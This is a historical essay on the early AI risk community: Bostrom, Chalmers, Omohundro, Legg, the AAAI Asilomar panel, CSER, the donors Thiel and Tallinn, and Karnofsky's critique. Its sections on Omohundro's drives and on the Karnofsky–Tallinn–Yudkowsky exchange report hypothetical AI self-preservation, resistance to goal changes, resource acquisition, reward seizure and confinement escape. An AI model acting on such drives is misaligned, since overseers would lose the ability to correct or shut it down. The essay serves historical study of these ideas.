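The fullest statement of the case in a journal was Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will", published in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, which covers philosophy and AI. His "orthogonality thesis" was that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. By intelligence he meant something like skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. He also argued for "instrumental convergence", the claim that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and ensuring their own survival.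 The same journal published a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on whether people could safely use an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions.

Burden and colleagues see the 2000s as a turn from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning about AI, using tools from decision theory. That seems a fair description of these papers, but Burden and colleagues' account of those years is mostly about Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and the main papers in philosophy journals came at the very end.

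### David Chalmers

David Chalmers was more eminent than any philosopher at the institute. By 2010 he had a chair at the Australian National University and a part-time post at New York University, and his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996) had made him one of the best-known living philosophers of mind. He also knew more about AI than most philosophers, because he had done his doctorate in cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's research group and had published on neural networks as a student.

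In *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers turned I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into an explicit argument. He used "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument ran roughly as follows:

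1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. His forecast was much more cautious than Yudkowsky's old target of 2010 or sooner. The argument depends heavily on the third premise, which requires each machine to be able to design a successor that improves on it by a similar proportion. If the improvements get smaller each time, the series could level off well short of AI++.

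Chalmers then asked how people could make the outcome good. He considered giving the machines suitable values and confining them to a simulated world from which they couldn't affect ours. He spent much of the rest of the paper on whether a person could survive having their mind copied into a computer, a question closer to his own specialty.

He too complained of neglect, noting that discussion of the Singularity had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's events. He thought it a shame that academics had resisted an important idea, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. Both institutes had been in touch with him before he published. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2009 and visited Bostrom's institute around the same time. A member of the Singularity Institute's staff, commenting on Sotala's comparison, credited the Summit with bringing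 him in.

The journal gathered 26 replies. Hanson agreed with much of the forecast but thought that anyone could reach it by extrapolating from history, and that conflicts between humans and more capable machines would be much like the familiar conflicts between generations. Shulman and Bostrom examined one supporting argument, that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. They pointed out that we would find that evolution had succeeded on our planet even if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion, so our own existence is weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to produce.

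AI researchers, including Marcus Hutter and Drew McDermott, also replied. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on the theory of self-improving programs, called his reply "Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!" and argued that research on such programs was further along than Chalmers and others realised.

Few if any earlier papers on the subject had drawn this much academic comment. Some of it came from people already in the discussion, including Goertzel and Kurzweil. But Chalmers's first paper on the subject led to a symposium in which Daniel Dennett and several AI researchers took part, while Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom had been making their arguments for years without one like it.

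### The January 2011 conference

The Oxford institute held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Bostrom's draft of *Superintelligence* circulated there, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. The organisers also handed out a questionnaire, for which *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reported 35 responses, a rate of about 41%.

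Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The others came from business and academic subjects including neuroscience, physics and literature. Sixteen of the 35 (46%) worked in computing of some kind, and the share in AI and robotics (23%) was about six times the share of AI workers in LessWrong's 2011 survey. Asked how much they had thought about the subject before they came, respondents averaged 3.75 out of five, where four meant a minor research focus or sustained study.

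The institute could evidently attract AI people, but the questionnaire didn't ask about rank, so the eight might have been professors or doctoral students. They had also chosen to attend a conference about the future of machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt", partly because some participants had come in groups that probably shared views.

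The median respondent expected a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. One respondent, asked what milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years, answered that it had already passed, because otherwise nobody would have funded such a discussion. Many respondents gave substantial probabilities to both an extremely good outcome and an extremely bad one. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between the fields, but the groups were so small that only a very large difference would have been detectable.

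### Does standing in philosophy count?

Bostrom had high standing in philosophy by about 2008, and Chalmers did in 2010. It is less clear whether standing in philosophy counts as high status when their concern was about the work of AI researchers.

The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that their standing as Oxford philosophers carried over to AI research. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation. By his own account, the university's AI researchers didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Bostrom's colleagues met a milder form of this hostility. Sandberg recalled that people working in AI doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that this was one reason the institute's members began to publish regularly at AI conferences.

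However, much of the dispute was philosophical. The Singularity Institute's founders had once assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, and writing better search algorithms could not show whether that was true. Philosophers have argued since David Hume, in the 18th century, about whether reason alone can determine what someone should want. An AI researcher who relied on a machine's intelligence to make it kind would be taking a side in that argument, and Bostrom was better qualified than most programmers to point this out. The complaint about neglect applied to philosophers as much as to anyone, and Chalmers was criticising his own profession as a senior member of it.

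I think the second answer is right about the complaint of neglect and the first is right about the complaint against AI research. A famous philosopher could get AI researchers to reply in print, which a self-taught writer usually couldn't. Chalmers did, as John Searle had in 1980 with his argument that a program can't understand language merely by manipulating symbols. But the researchers who replied to Chalmers kept their jobs, their funding and their own views of what was worth working on, regardless of what he thought.

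Even by a generous standard of eminence, no eminent philosopher was sounding the alarm about AI at the beginning. *The End of the World* (1996), by the Canadian philosophy professor John Leslie, included intelligent machines among many other threats, but only as a small part of the book. When the SL4 mailing list and the Singularity Institute started in 2000, Bostrom was just finishing his doctorate, and Chalmers wouldn't publish on the subject for another ten years.

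## AI researchers and senior scientists who voiced concern

Bill Joy, an eminent software engineer rather than an AI researcher, raised an alarm in 2000. He had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in the April issue of *Wired*, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could drive humans to extinction (Joy, 2000). He wrote that robots and engineered germs, unlike a bomb that goes off once, might copy themselves, and that a small group with the right knowledge could make them.

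Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030. He quoted a long passage on how people might lose control without the machines attacking them. People would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy found the passage in a book by Ray Kurzweil, which revealed only on the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He also quoted Hans Moravec, a founder of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme, who thought robots would eventually succeed humans.

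Joy proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and the research that led to them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be much harder to verify for technologies that companies wanted to sell. His position was a grievance in Frickel and Gross's sense, because most of his colleagues thought that more knowledge and better technology were good.

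Joy had very high standing in computing but little in AI. He had worked on Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system, which became so popular that he never finished his PhD, and he had helped design Sun's microprocessors. But he called himself more a computer architect than a scientist and wrote that he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. In a reply to Joy, Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy had co-chaired the president's advisory committee on information technology and had repeated his warning on CNN.

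Joy raised the subject twice at events sponsored by the Aspen Institute. He also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work with the Pugwash conferences on arms control. But he kept working on software reliability and founded no organisation to pursue relinquishment. Nine years after his essay, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) gave Joy as its example of a scientist who found the Singularity plausible and unnerving.

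The essay appeared two months after the first email on SL4 and three months before the founding of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky still wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, so in the spring of 2000 the best-known critic of intelligent machines and the future organisers of the AI risk community were on opposite sides.

### Voicing a worry and organising around it

Joy voiced a worry but did little to organise other people around it. An eminent person can write an essay in a few months and reach a huge audience, but readers who agree may have nothing to do next. Building a movement means giving them something to join, which usually takes money, meetings, jobs and a problem to work on.

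Working on AI risk for years without organising anyone is enough to make someone a core contributor to the field, but it doesn't create a movement either.

Some of the most distinguished people in computing had voiced the worry long before Joy. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, though Burden and colleagues note that he had admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing arguments for his views on machine intelligence. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really want. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965. None of them founded a movement, and people who took up the question around 2000 could draw on their writings but had no students or institutions devoted to it.

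### Steve Omohundro and the drives of AI systems

Steve Omohundro had a doctorate in physics and had been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois. By 2007 he was running a small company, Self-Aware Systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. By "drives" he meant tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteracted them.

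A machine whose only goal is to win chess games has a reason to improve itself, because a better version would win more. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. A machine that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay to trade C for B, B for A and then A for C, ending up where it started with less money. Omohundro concluded that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.

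The machine would then try to protect this function, because it would win fewer chess games if someone rewrote the function to value draughts instead. It would also guard against corruption of whatever it used to measure its success. It would avoid damage because a broken machine can't win games, and it would acquire resources because more computing power would improve its play. It would do all this even if nobody had programmed it to be hostile or afraid of death.

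The argument is weaker for systems that pursue a goal less consistently. Burden and colleagues point out that humans are often irrational and don't obviously maximise any utility function, so general intelligence doesn't seem to require maximising one. Omohundro would presumably reply that people can't rewrite their own minds, while a self-improving machine could remove its inconsistencies. That is plausible, but it assumes that the machine is already consistent enough to want to remove them.

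Omohundro presented the paper at the University of Memphis on 3 March 2008 (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), during the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Ben Goertzel co-edited the proceedings. The audience already took human-level AI seriously, which most AI researchers did not, so acceptance there brought little recognition from the wider field. The paper had more influence through Bostrom, who developed its idea into his thesis of instrumental convergence.

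Omohundro had already written a paper on self-improving AI, and he later contributed a chapter on rational AI to *Singularity Hypotheses*. He therefore counts as a core contributor, and he had better academic credentials in computing than anyone on the Singularity Institute's research staff. But he was no longer a professor, so he had no students and no say in academic appointments.

### Shane Legg

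Shane Legg, a New Zealander, came to AI risk through the small circle that included Goertzel and Yudkowsky. He worked at Goertzel's company Webmind and posted on SL4. According to *Shane Legg*, an online biography, he and Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s, when talking about it "would put you on the lunatic fringe".

Legg then acquired the credentials that most of SL4 lacked. He took a doctorate at the University of Lugano in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), built on this model to define a general measure of intelligence. The measure scores an agent by how well it would do across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones.

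In the last chapter Legg asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He complained that superintelligent machines were an "almost taboo" subject among researchers, and argued that even a small chance of building one was reason to prepare. He recommended the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organisation on the subject, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in a mainstream peer-reviewed journal.

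In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called Legg's thesis "award-winning" and likewise complained that most AI researchers avoided discussing intelligence. Legg had received a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, so some of his recognition came from people who already shared his interests.

Legg next took a research post at University College London's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people at a transhumanist meeting in London. Wood (2009) summarised the talk's closing argument in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would be extremely powerful, and that researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building brain-like AI,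 and the most promising would get time on supercomputers, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI.

The following year Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman to build general AI. In an interview with LessWrong, which NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* dates to 2011, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

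He also doubted that anyone could make general AI safe before knowing how it would work. That doubt helps explain how he could hold these views and still start an AI company, but it was also convenient for someone who wanted to build the technology.

Legg eventually organised more AI researchers than anyone else who had posted on SL4, but he did so to build AI. Before 2013 his writing on AI's risks consisted mainly of part of a thesis, some talks and posts, and interviews, which makes him a borderline core contributor. His standing at the time is easy to exaggerate because DeepMind later became famous. In 2010 he was a postdoctoral researcher who had finished his doctorate two years earlier, and few people had heard of his new company, DeepMind.

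### Bill Hibbard and Roman Yampolskiy

Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist who had criticised the Singularity Institute's guidelines in 2003, kept up the argument for years. In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated drafts of his two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which he attacked the idea of training a machine to value human happiness. He thought a machine that learned about happiness from pictures of smiling people might fill space with tiny smiling faces.

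In *Two draft papers*, posted to SL4 and three other mailing lists, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had relied on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, and hadn't demonstrated a general problem with this kind of learning. The objection was partly fair, since a better learner would make fewer mistakes about faces. But a machine can learn its training examples perfectly and still have the wrong goal if the examples don't distinguish that goal from the right one.

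Hibbard later wrote technical papers on how to design an AI's goals, and in 2012 the Singularity Institute gave one of them a prize for the best paper on the safety of general AI. He was clearly a core contributor, but most of the recognition for his AI work came from the community he had criticised for years.

Roman Yampolskiy received his doctorate in computer science from the University at Buffalo in 2008 and then taught at the University of Louisville, where he worked on computer security and on identifying people by their behaviour. From about 2011 he also wrote regularly about AI risk. He argued that researchers should treat dangerous AI as a safety engineering problem and stop trying to give machines human ethics.

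In "Leakproofing the Singularity" (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2012), Yampolskiy applied the old security problem of preventing a program from leaking information to an AI confined to a computer. He proposed strict limits on what the AI could communicate to the people guarding it. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments had explored the same question, but Yampolskiy brought professional training in security to it. Few people before 2013 both held a university post in computer science and did sustained work on AI risk, as he did, but he was a junior academic at a university not known for AI.

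### The panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz had much higher professional standing than Hibbard or Yampolskiy. He was a senior researcher at Microsoft and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. In 2008 he commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures, which he co-chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University.

AAAI lists 25 members, counting the chairs, among them Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They were some of the most respected people in AI. None of them worked for the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute.

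The panel's terms of reference cited Good on the intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge on the Singularity. The members were to consider when AI might succeed, whether people could lose control of it, and whether the field needed research guidelines. They divided into three groups, chaired by David McAllester (the pace of progress and control), Milind Tambe (disruptive advances), and David Waltz (ethics and law).

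After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of them met at Asilomar in California. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February 2009, while The New York Times gives 25 February. Horvitz and Selman chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The biologists, unlike the AI researchers, had halted some of their experiments before they met, and they went on to produce safety guidelines.

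Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's group on control suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to shorter-term problems. The panel also discussed privacy, criminals' use of AI, legal liability for the mistakes of autonomous systems, and machines that appear to have feelings.

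The panel's members nevertheless agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of an "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. Horvitz told The New York Times that some research might have to take place in a high-security laboratory.

McAllester, who chaired the group on control, did not share the scepticism about self-improving machines. Fortnow (2009), a theoretical computer scientist, reported a conversation with him in the blog post *The Singularity*. McAllester expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer would make itself better and then repeat the process. He thought the Singularity would definitely happen eventually and could come within a couple of decades. A senior AI researcher therefore accepted much of the Singularity Institute's forecast, but Fortnow mentioned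 no warning from him, so the post doesn't show that he feared the Singularity.

Horvitz's complaint was partly about the people raising the alarm. He said that AI researchers would eventually have to respond to the "rising voice of the technorati" and to people who feared intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the belief that God will suddenly take the faithful up to heaven. Martin Rees had made the same comparison a few years earlier. Selman recalled in a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings had come "from outside AI" and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

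The interim report gave little argument for this confidence beyond the field's steady and somewhat disappointing progress, which proved a poor predictor of later progress. Selman said that sentiment among AI researchers had changed within five years, mainly because machines had begun to see and hear. He added that the field had not anticipated the success of neural networks, and that many researchers had moved away from them.

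It is hard to say how much the meeting changed anyone's mind at the time. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and convinced that Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about how much personal data companies were collecting.

Little followed the AAAI panel's work before 2013. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) advertised a one-hour session in July at which six members would present the work at one of the field's main conferences. The chairs published their interim report in August. The version reprinted in an academic book, Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012), was still the interim report. Horvitz proposed a longer programme to Stanford University only in early 2014. His *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) listed loss of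 control among its topics, along with privacy, law, jobs and warfare.

The panel is nevertheless good evidence that leading AI researchers could organise when they wanted to. Horvitz got two dozen busy and eminent people to spend months on the future of AI, while the Singularity Institute was having trouble hiring a single mathematician. But the panel as a whole did not share the Institute's concern about AI risk.

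### Russell and Norvig's textbook

Stuart Russell was a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig was director of research at Google. Students around the world learned AI from their *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to Timelines, the third edition, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI.

Russell and Norvig discussed the idea near the end of the book, in a section on the ethics and risks of AI. They listed the end of the human race among the possible results of success in AI, and mentioned Omohundro's suggestion that even a chess program might be dangerous. They also reported Yudkowsky's view that designers should build in friendliness from the start, but recognise that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns.

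This went beyond a passing citation but stopped short of an endorsement, and it came from people with very high standing in AI. It appeared only four months after Horvitz and Selman had reported their panel's scepticism, so the field's leaders evidently didn't all agree. But it took up only a few pages of a book of more than 1,000. Most of the rest taught students how to build AI systems, and a student who wanted to work on Friendly AI would have found few supervisors. Russell became a leading advocate of research on controlling AI only after 2012.

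### A centre at Cambridge

In August 2011 Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Singularity Institute donor, spoke at a physics conference in Copenhagen. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post by an audience member who admitted to not knowing much about the topic, reports that Tallinn had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to humans. He feared that such machines would wipe us out and wished more people would think about the risk.

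Tallinn had more success with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a senior chair at Cambridge. The two shared a taxi in Copenhagen that summer, and Price later recalled Tallinn estimating that his own chance of dying in an AI accident was as high as his chance of dying from cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to Rees, a Cambridge astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

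In November 2012 the three announced plans for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. They wanted it to study AI along with threats such as engineered diseases, nuclear war and climate change.

Rees had been warning publicly about catastrophes for a decade. In *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100, but he was more concerned about biotechnology than about AI. He lent some of his own standing to the concern about AI by helping to found the centre.

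Of the cases here, the Cambridge plan best fits Frickel and Gross's account. Eminent people complained that academics were neglecting a danger, and used their position to start an organisation. But this came 12 years after the Singularity Institute was founded, and in 2012 the centre was still a plan with no research staff. Neither Price nor Rees worked in AI, and Tallinn had taken up the idea from the existing community before he brought it to Price.

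### Standing in AI and sustained work

The table gives each person's standing when they raised the subject and what they had done about it by the end of 2012.

| Person | Standing in AI | Standing elsewhere | Sustained work on AI risk | Organised others around AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy | Slight | Very high in computing | No | Made a few proposals |
| Steve Omohundro | Moderate | Former computer science professor | Yes | No |
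| Shane Legg | Junior | Slight | Borderline | No, but co-founded an AI company |
| Bill Hibbard | Slight | Moderate in scientific visualisation | Yes | No |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Junior | Junior in computer security | Yes, from about 2011 | No |
| Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman | Very high | High in computer science | One broad study | Yes, for about a year |
| Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig | Very high | High in computer science | No | No |
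| Huw Price | None | High in philosophy | No | Yes, from 2012 |
| Martin Rees | None | Very high in astronomy and public life | On catastrophes in general | Yes, from 2012 |
| Jaan Tallinn | None | High in the technology business | Talks and donations | Yes, from 2012 |

Horvitz, Selman, Russell and Norvig had very high standing in AI, but none of them did sustained work on AI risk before 2013. Omohundro, Hibbard and Yampolskiy did, and all three had doctorates and had worked in computing at universities. Their backgrounds are the best evidence that the early community was not simply self-taught. But none of the three was prominent enough in the field that other AI researchers would have found their concerns hard to ignore.

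The strength of this pattern depends partly on the word "sustained". If a single serious discussion were enough, Russell and Norvig would count, and so would the panel members who wanted research on intelligence explosions. The community would then look much more distinguished, but it would include people who had spent only a few days of a decades-long career on the subject. The Singularity Institute could also have claimed every scientist who spoke at one of its Summits.

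## Donors, advisers and endorsements as a source of standing

Respected scientists who spoke at Singularity Summits added to the Singularity Institute's standing. This mattered because the charity's researchers had few credentials, and journalists and donors who couldn't judge their argument about AI could still see who was willing to appear with them. But people can speak at a conference, or help pay for one, without sharing its organisers' beliefs.

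Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes, he told them that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with the institute, for example as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission and its ability to carry it out. The staff replied that some quite impressive people did, and that the biggest two were probably Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn.

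### Thiel's money

Thiel had co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook. The interviewer in Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* introduced him as an adviser to the Singularity Institute, among other things. The interviewer recalled first meeting him on the eve of the second Summit, at a party for perhaps 100 technology people in Thiel's San Francisco house.

He was also the institute's main donor. He gave $250,000 in the year before the interview, between 36% and 50% of the institute's income by the staff's rough estimate. The true share was probably near the bottom of that range, because Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, told Karnofsky after the interview that the institute had taken in $631,794 in 2009 and would report more for 2010. If he made the gift in 2010, it was less than 40% of that year's receipts, though it would still have covered half of the institute's annual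 spending.

Thiel kept giving after 2012. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) announced $150,000 from him outright and another $100,000 if other donors matched it, which they did. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists his foundation's lifetime total as $1,627,000.

Thiel supported the institute for years, but there is little sign that he shared its fear of AI. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's Contrarian Strategy* (2014), he "crafts his gifts to make a point", and his foundation also gave $350,000 to a company that grew leather and meat from animal cells. A speaker's biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, mentioned that he funded the institute's "artificial intelligence research", which could describe a donor who wanted AI soon or one who feared it. Karnofsky had watched Thiel speak at Summits and thought he wanted faster innovation in general. That goal is hard to reconcile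 with the institute's view that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default.

Thiel has since become openly hostile to people who worry about AI. On the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said he opposed "so-called rationalism". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes a 2025 lecture in which he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose salary he had once helped to pay. Thiel may have changed his mind since 2007, so the lecture is poor evidence of what he believed then, but it fits Karnofsky's impression from the time.

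### Tallinn's agreement

Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, was a more convincing endorser because he had examined the argument before donating. The staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal, had found no one, and had become a donor and an open supporter. By MIRI's count, he has given $1,631,447, almost exactly as much as Thiel's foundation.

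Tallinn also defended the argument in public. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) released the record of a phone call and six weeks of emails, in which Tallinn put the chance of "us dying" in an AI disaster at 10% or more. He compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if it may be too early to find one. He gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years, and Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound unreasonable.

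Tallinn also vouched for the institute's staff. He had programmed computers for most of his life, and he judged the staff to be very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. But he was known for his work in internet telephony, and he admitted that he knew little about the institute's research. His support was good evidence that a capable engineer could study the case for worrying about AI risk and be persuaded, but weaker evidence that the institute could do anything about that risk.

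The story of his search is also less impressive than it sounds, partly because the staff didn't say whom he had asked. Karnofsky suggested that few people had given knockdown answers to the institute's arguments because those best placed to do so were mostly ignoring it. This fits how leading AI researchers at Asilomar had set aside the risk of losing control of AI two years earlier, without much argument.

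### Kurzweil, the advisers and the Summit speakers

Ray Kurzweil was probably the supporter best known to the general public. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography lists a bachelor's degree and 13 honorary doctorates, and quotes *Inc.* magazine calling him the "rightful heir to Thomas Edison". He spoke at the Summits, but he and the institute disagreed about safety. Karnofsky understood him to think that openness and strong institutions could keep AI safe, while Yudkowsky described his solution as merging humans with machines. Neither thought Kurzweil believed in Friendly AI, the institute's own proposed solution.

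The Summit speakers had even looser ties to the argument. LittleSis' *Leadership & Staff*, part of an online database of connections among influential people, lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, the investor Steve Jurvetson and the livestock-equipment designer Temple Grandin. Some were very eminent, but their appearance shows only that they considered the event respectable enough to attend.

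A famous speaker could draw an audience to the Summit, and a few people in that audience might stay involved. Luke Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing in David Chalmers, as well as Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member.

The institute made almost no use of its advisers beyond listing their names on its website, which may have reassured visitors. In the discussion under a critical post by Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that he telephoned the advisers when he took over, and that most were pleasantly surprised because nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to found, later had better-known advisers, including Stuart Russell and the philosopher Peter Singer, whom it announced in *Advisory board additions*.

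The table separates what each supporter had given the institute by 2012.

| Supporter | Money | Platform | Agreement with the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | About $250,000 in one year | Adviser, Summit co-founder and speaker | No public statement that Karnofsky could find |
| Jaan Tallinn | Donor | Planned to speak at the 2011 Summit | Yes, in detail |
| Ray Kurzweil | Unclear | Summit co-founder and speaker | Expected a Singularity, but had other ideas about safety |
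| Most Summit speakers | None known | One or more talks | None known |

Only Tallinn had clearly given both money and agreement, and neither he nor Thiel had any standing in AI research.

### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky was a sympathetic critic. In June 2010 he wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that AI carried enormous risks, that managing them deserved serious discussion, and that it was a shame so many people laughed it off. But he also wrote that the institute wasn't a strong opportunity for a donor to do good. He reaffirmed both views in January 2012.

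In the 2011 interview he explained that he knew little about AI himself, so he used the opinions and standing of people who should know more as evidence. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and those he knew personally mostly disagreed with the arguments for the same reasons he did. He also saw no achievement by the institute's staff that many people had attempted and few had managed. He suggested that anyone with rare insight into general AI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

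He wanted patents or products as a test, even though he didn't think the mission itself required them, because outsiders couldn't otherwise tell a team with unusual insight from one that merely believed it had some.

Some of the institute's supporters argued that so much was at stake that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. On this view, a donor would hardly need to ask who was doing the work. Karnofsky rejected the argument, and so did the institute's staff, who told him they didn't rely on it. They therefore agreed that the institute needed to show it was competent.

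In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his case at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the institute. He complained again about the lack of impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views, and he offered to shift his position somewhat if they made one. He objected that the staff seemed to consider themselves unusually rational without the successes to support this belief. He also brought up a 2009 embezzlement that had cost the institute 22% of that year's budget.

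Most of the post, however, was about the argument, and Karnofsky's objections to it didn't depend on anyone's credentials. He supposed that the institute had designed an AI to maximise a "Friendly" goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody could test the theory before the world's fate depended on it. To illustrate this, he quoted Wei Dai's point that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find that the proof was wrong, or that they had defined security badly.

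Karnofsky's most original objection was that an advanced AI needn't act in the world. Google Maps, for example, works out which route scores best and shows it to a driver, who is free to ignore it. He called such a program a "tool", in contrast to an "agent", which would carry out the best action it found. He believed that almost all existing software worked as a tool and that general AI could do the same. He thought the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by planning for agents.

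### The replies

Tallinn had answered this point in 2011. He thought it would be trivial to turn a powerful tool into an agent, because a short program could repeatedly query it for the best action and then perform that action. In his example, the program queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that the conversion was probably easy, but he doubted that a careful owner would want it or that a greedy one would heed research on Friendly AI.

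Yudkowsky added that much software already acted without human approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. People also can't check all the advice they receive. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein as a cure for cancer, its users might have no way to verify the claim. These were good replies, and they weakened Karnofsky's case that tools were the safe and natural default, but they did little to show that the institute's own plan would work.

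The institute had less to offer in endorsements. Its best one from within AI came from Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google. In Karnofsky and Tallinn's exchange, Tallinn reported that Looks had told the January 2011 conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". A commenter on Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012) reported Muehlhauser as saying that Looks was now quite conscious of safety and supported the institute. Both reports are second-hand, and one developer's support does not show that the field agreed, but Looks was building the kind of system that the institute feared.

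Another attempt to cite an expert went badly. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that Marcus Hutter had realised, after talking to the institute's staff, that the ideal agent in Hutter's own mathematical model would kill its users and seize control of its reward. When a LessWrong reader asked Hutter about this, he answered, "I never said that," and called these mainly open questions. Yudkowsky suspected that Hutter had talked himself out of the conclusion, but allowed that he might have misremembered. Carl Shulman, who had seemed to confirm the story, turned out to be thinking of a conversation with Jürgen Schmidhuber.

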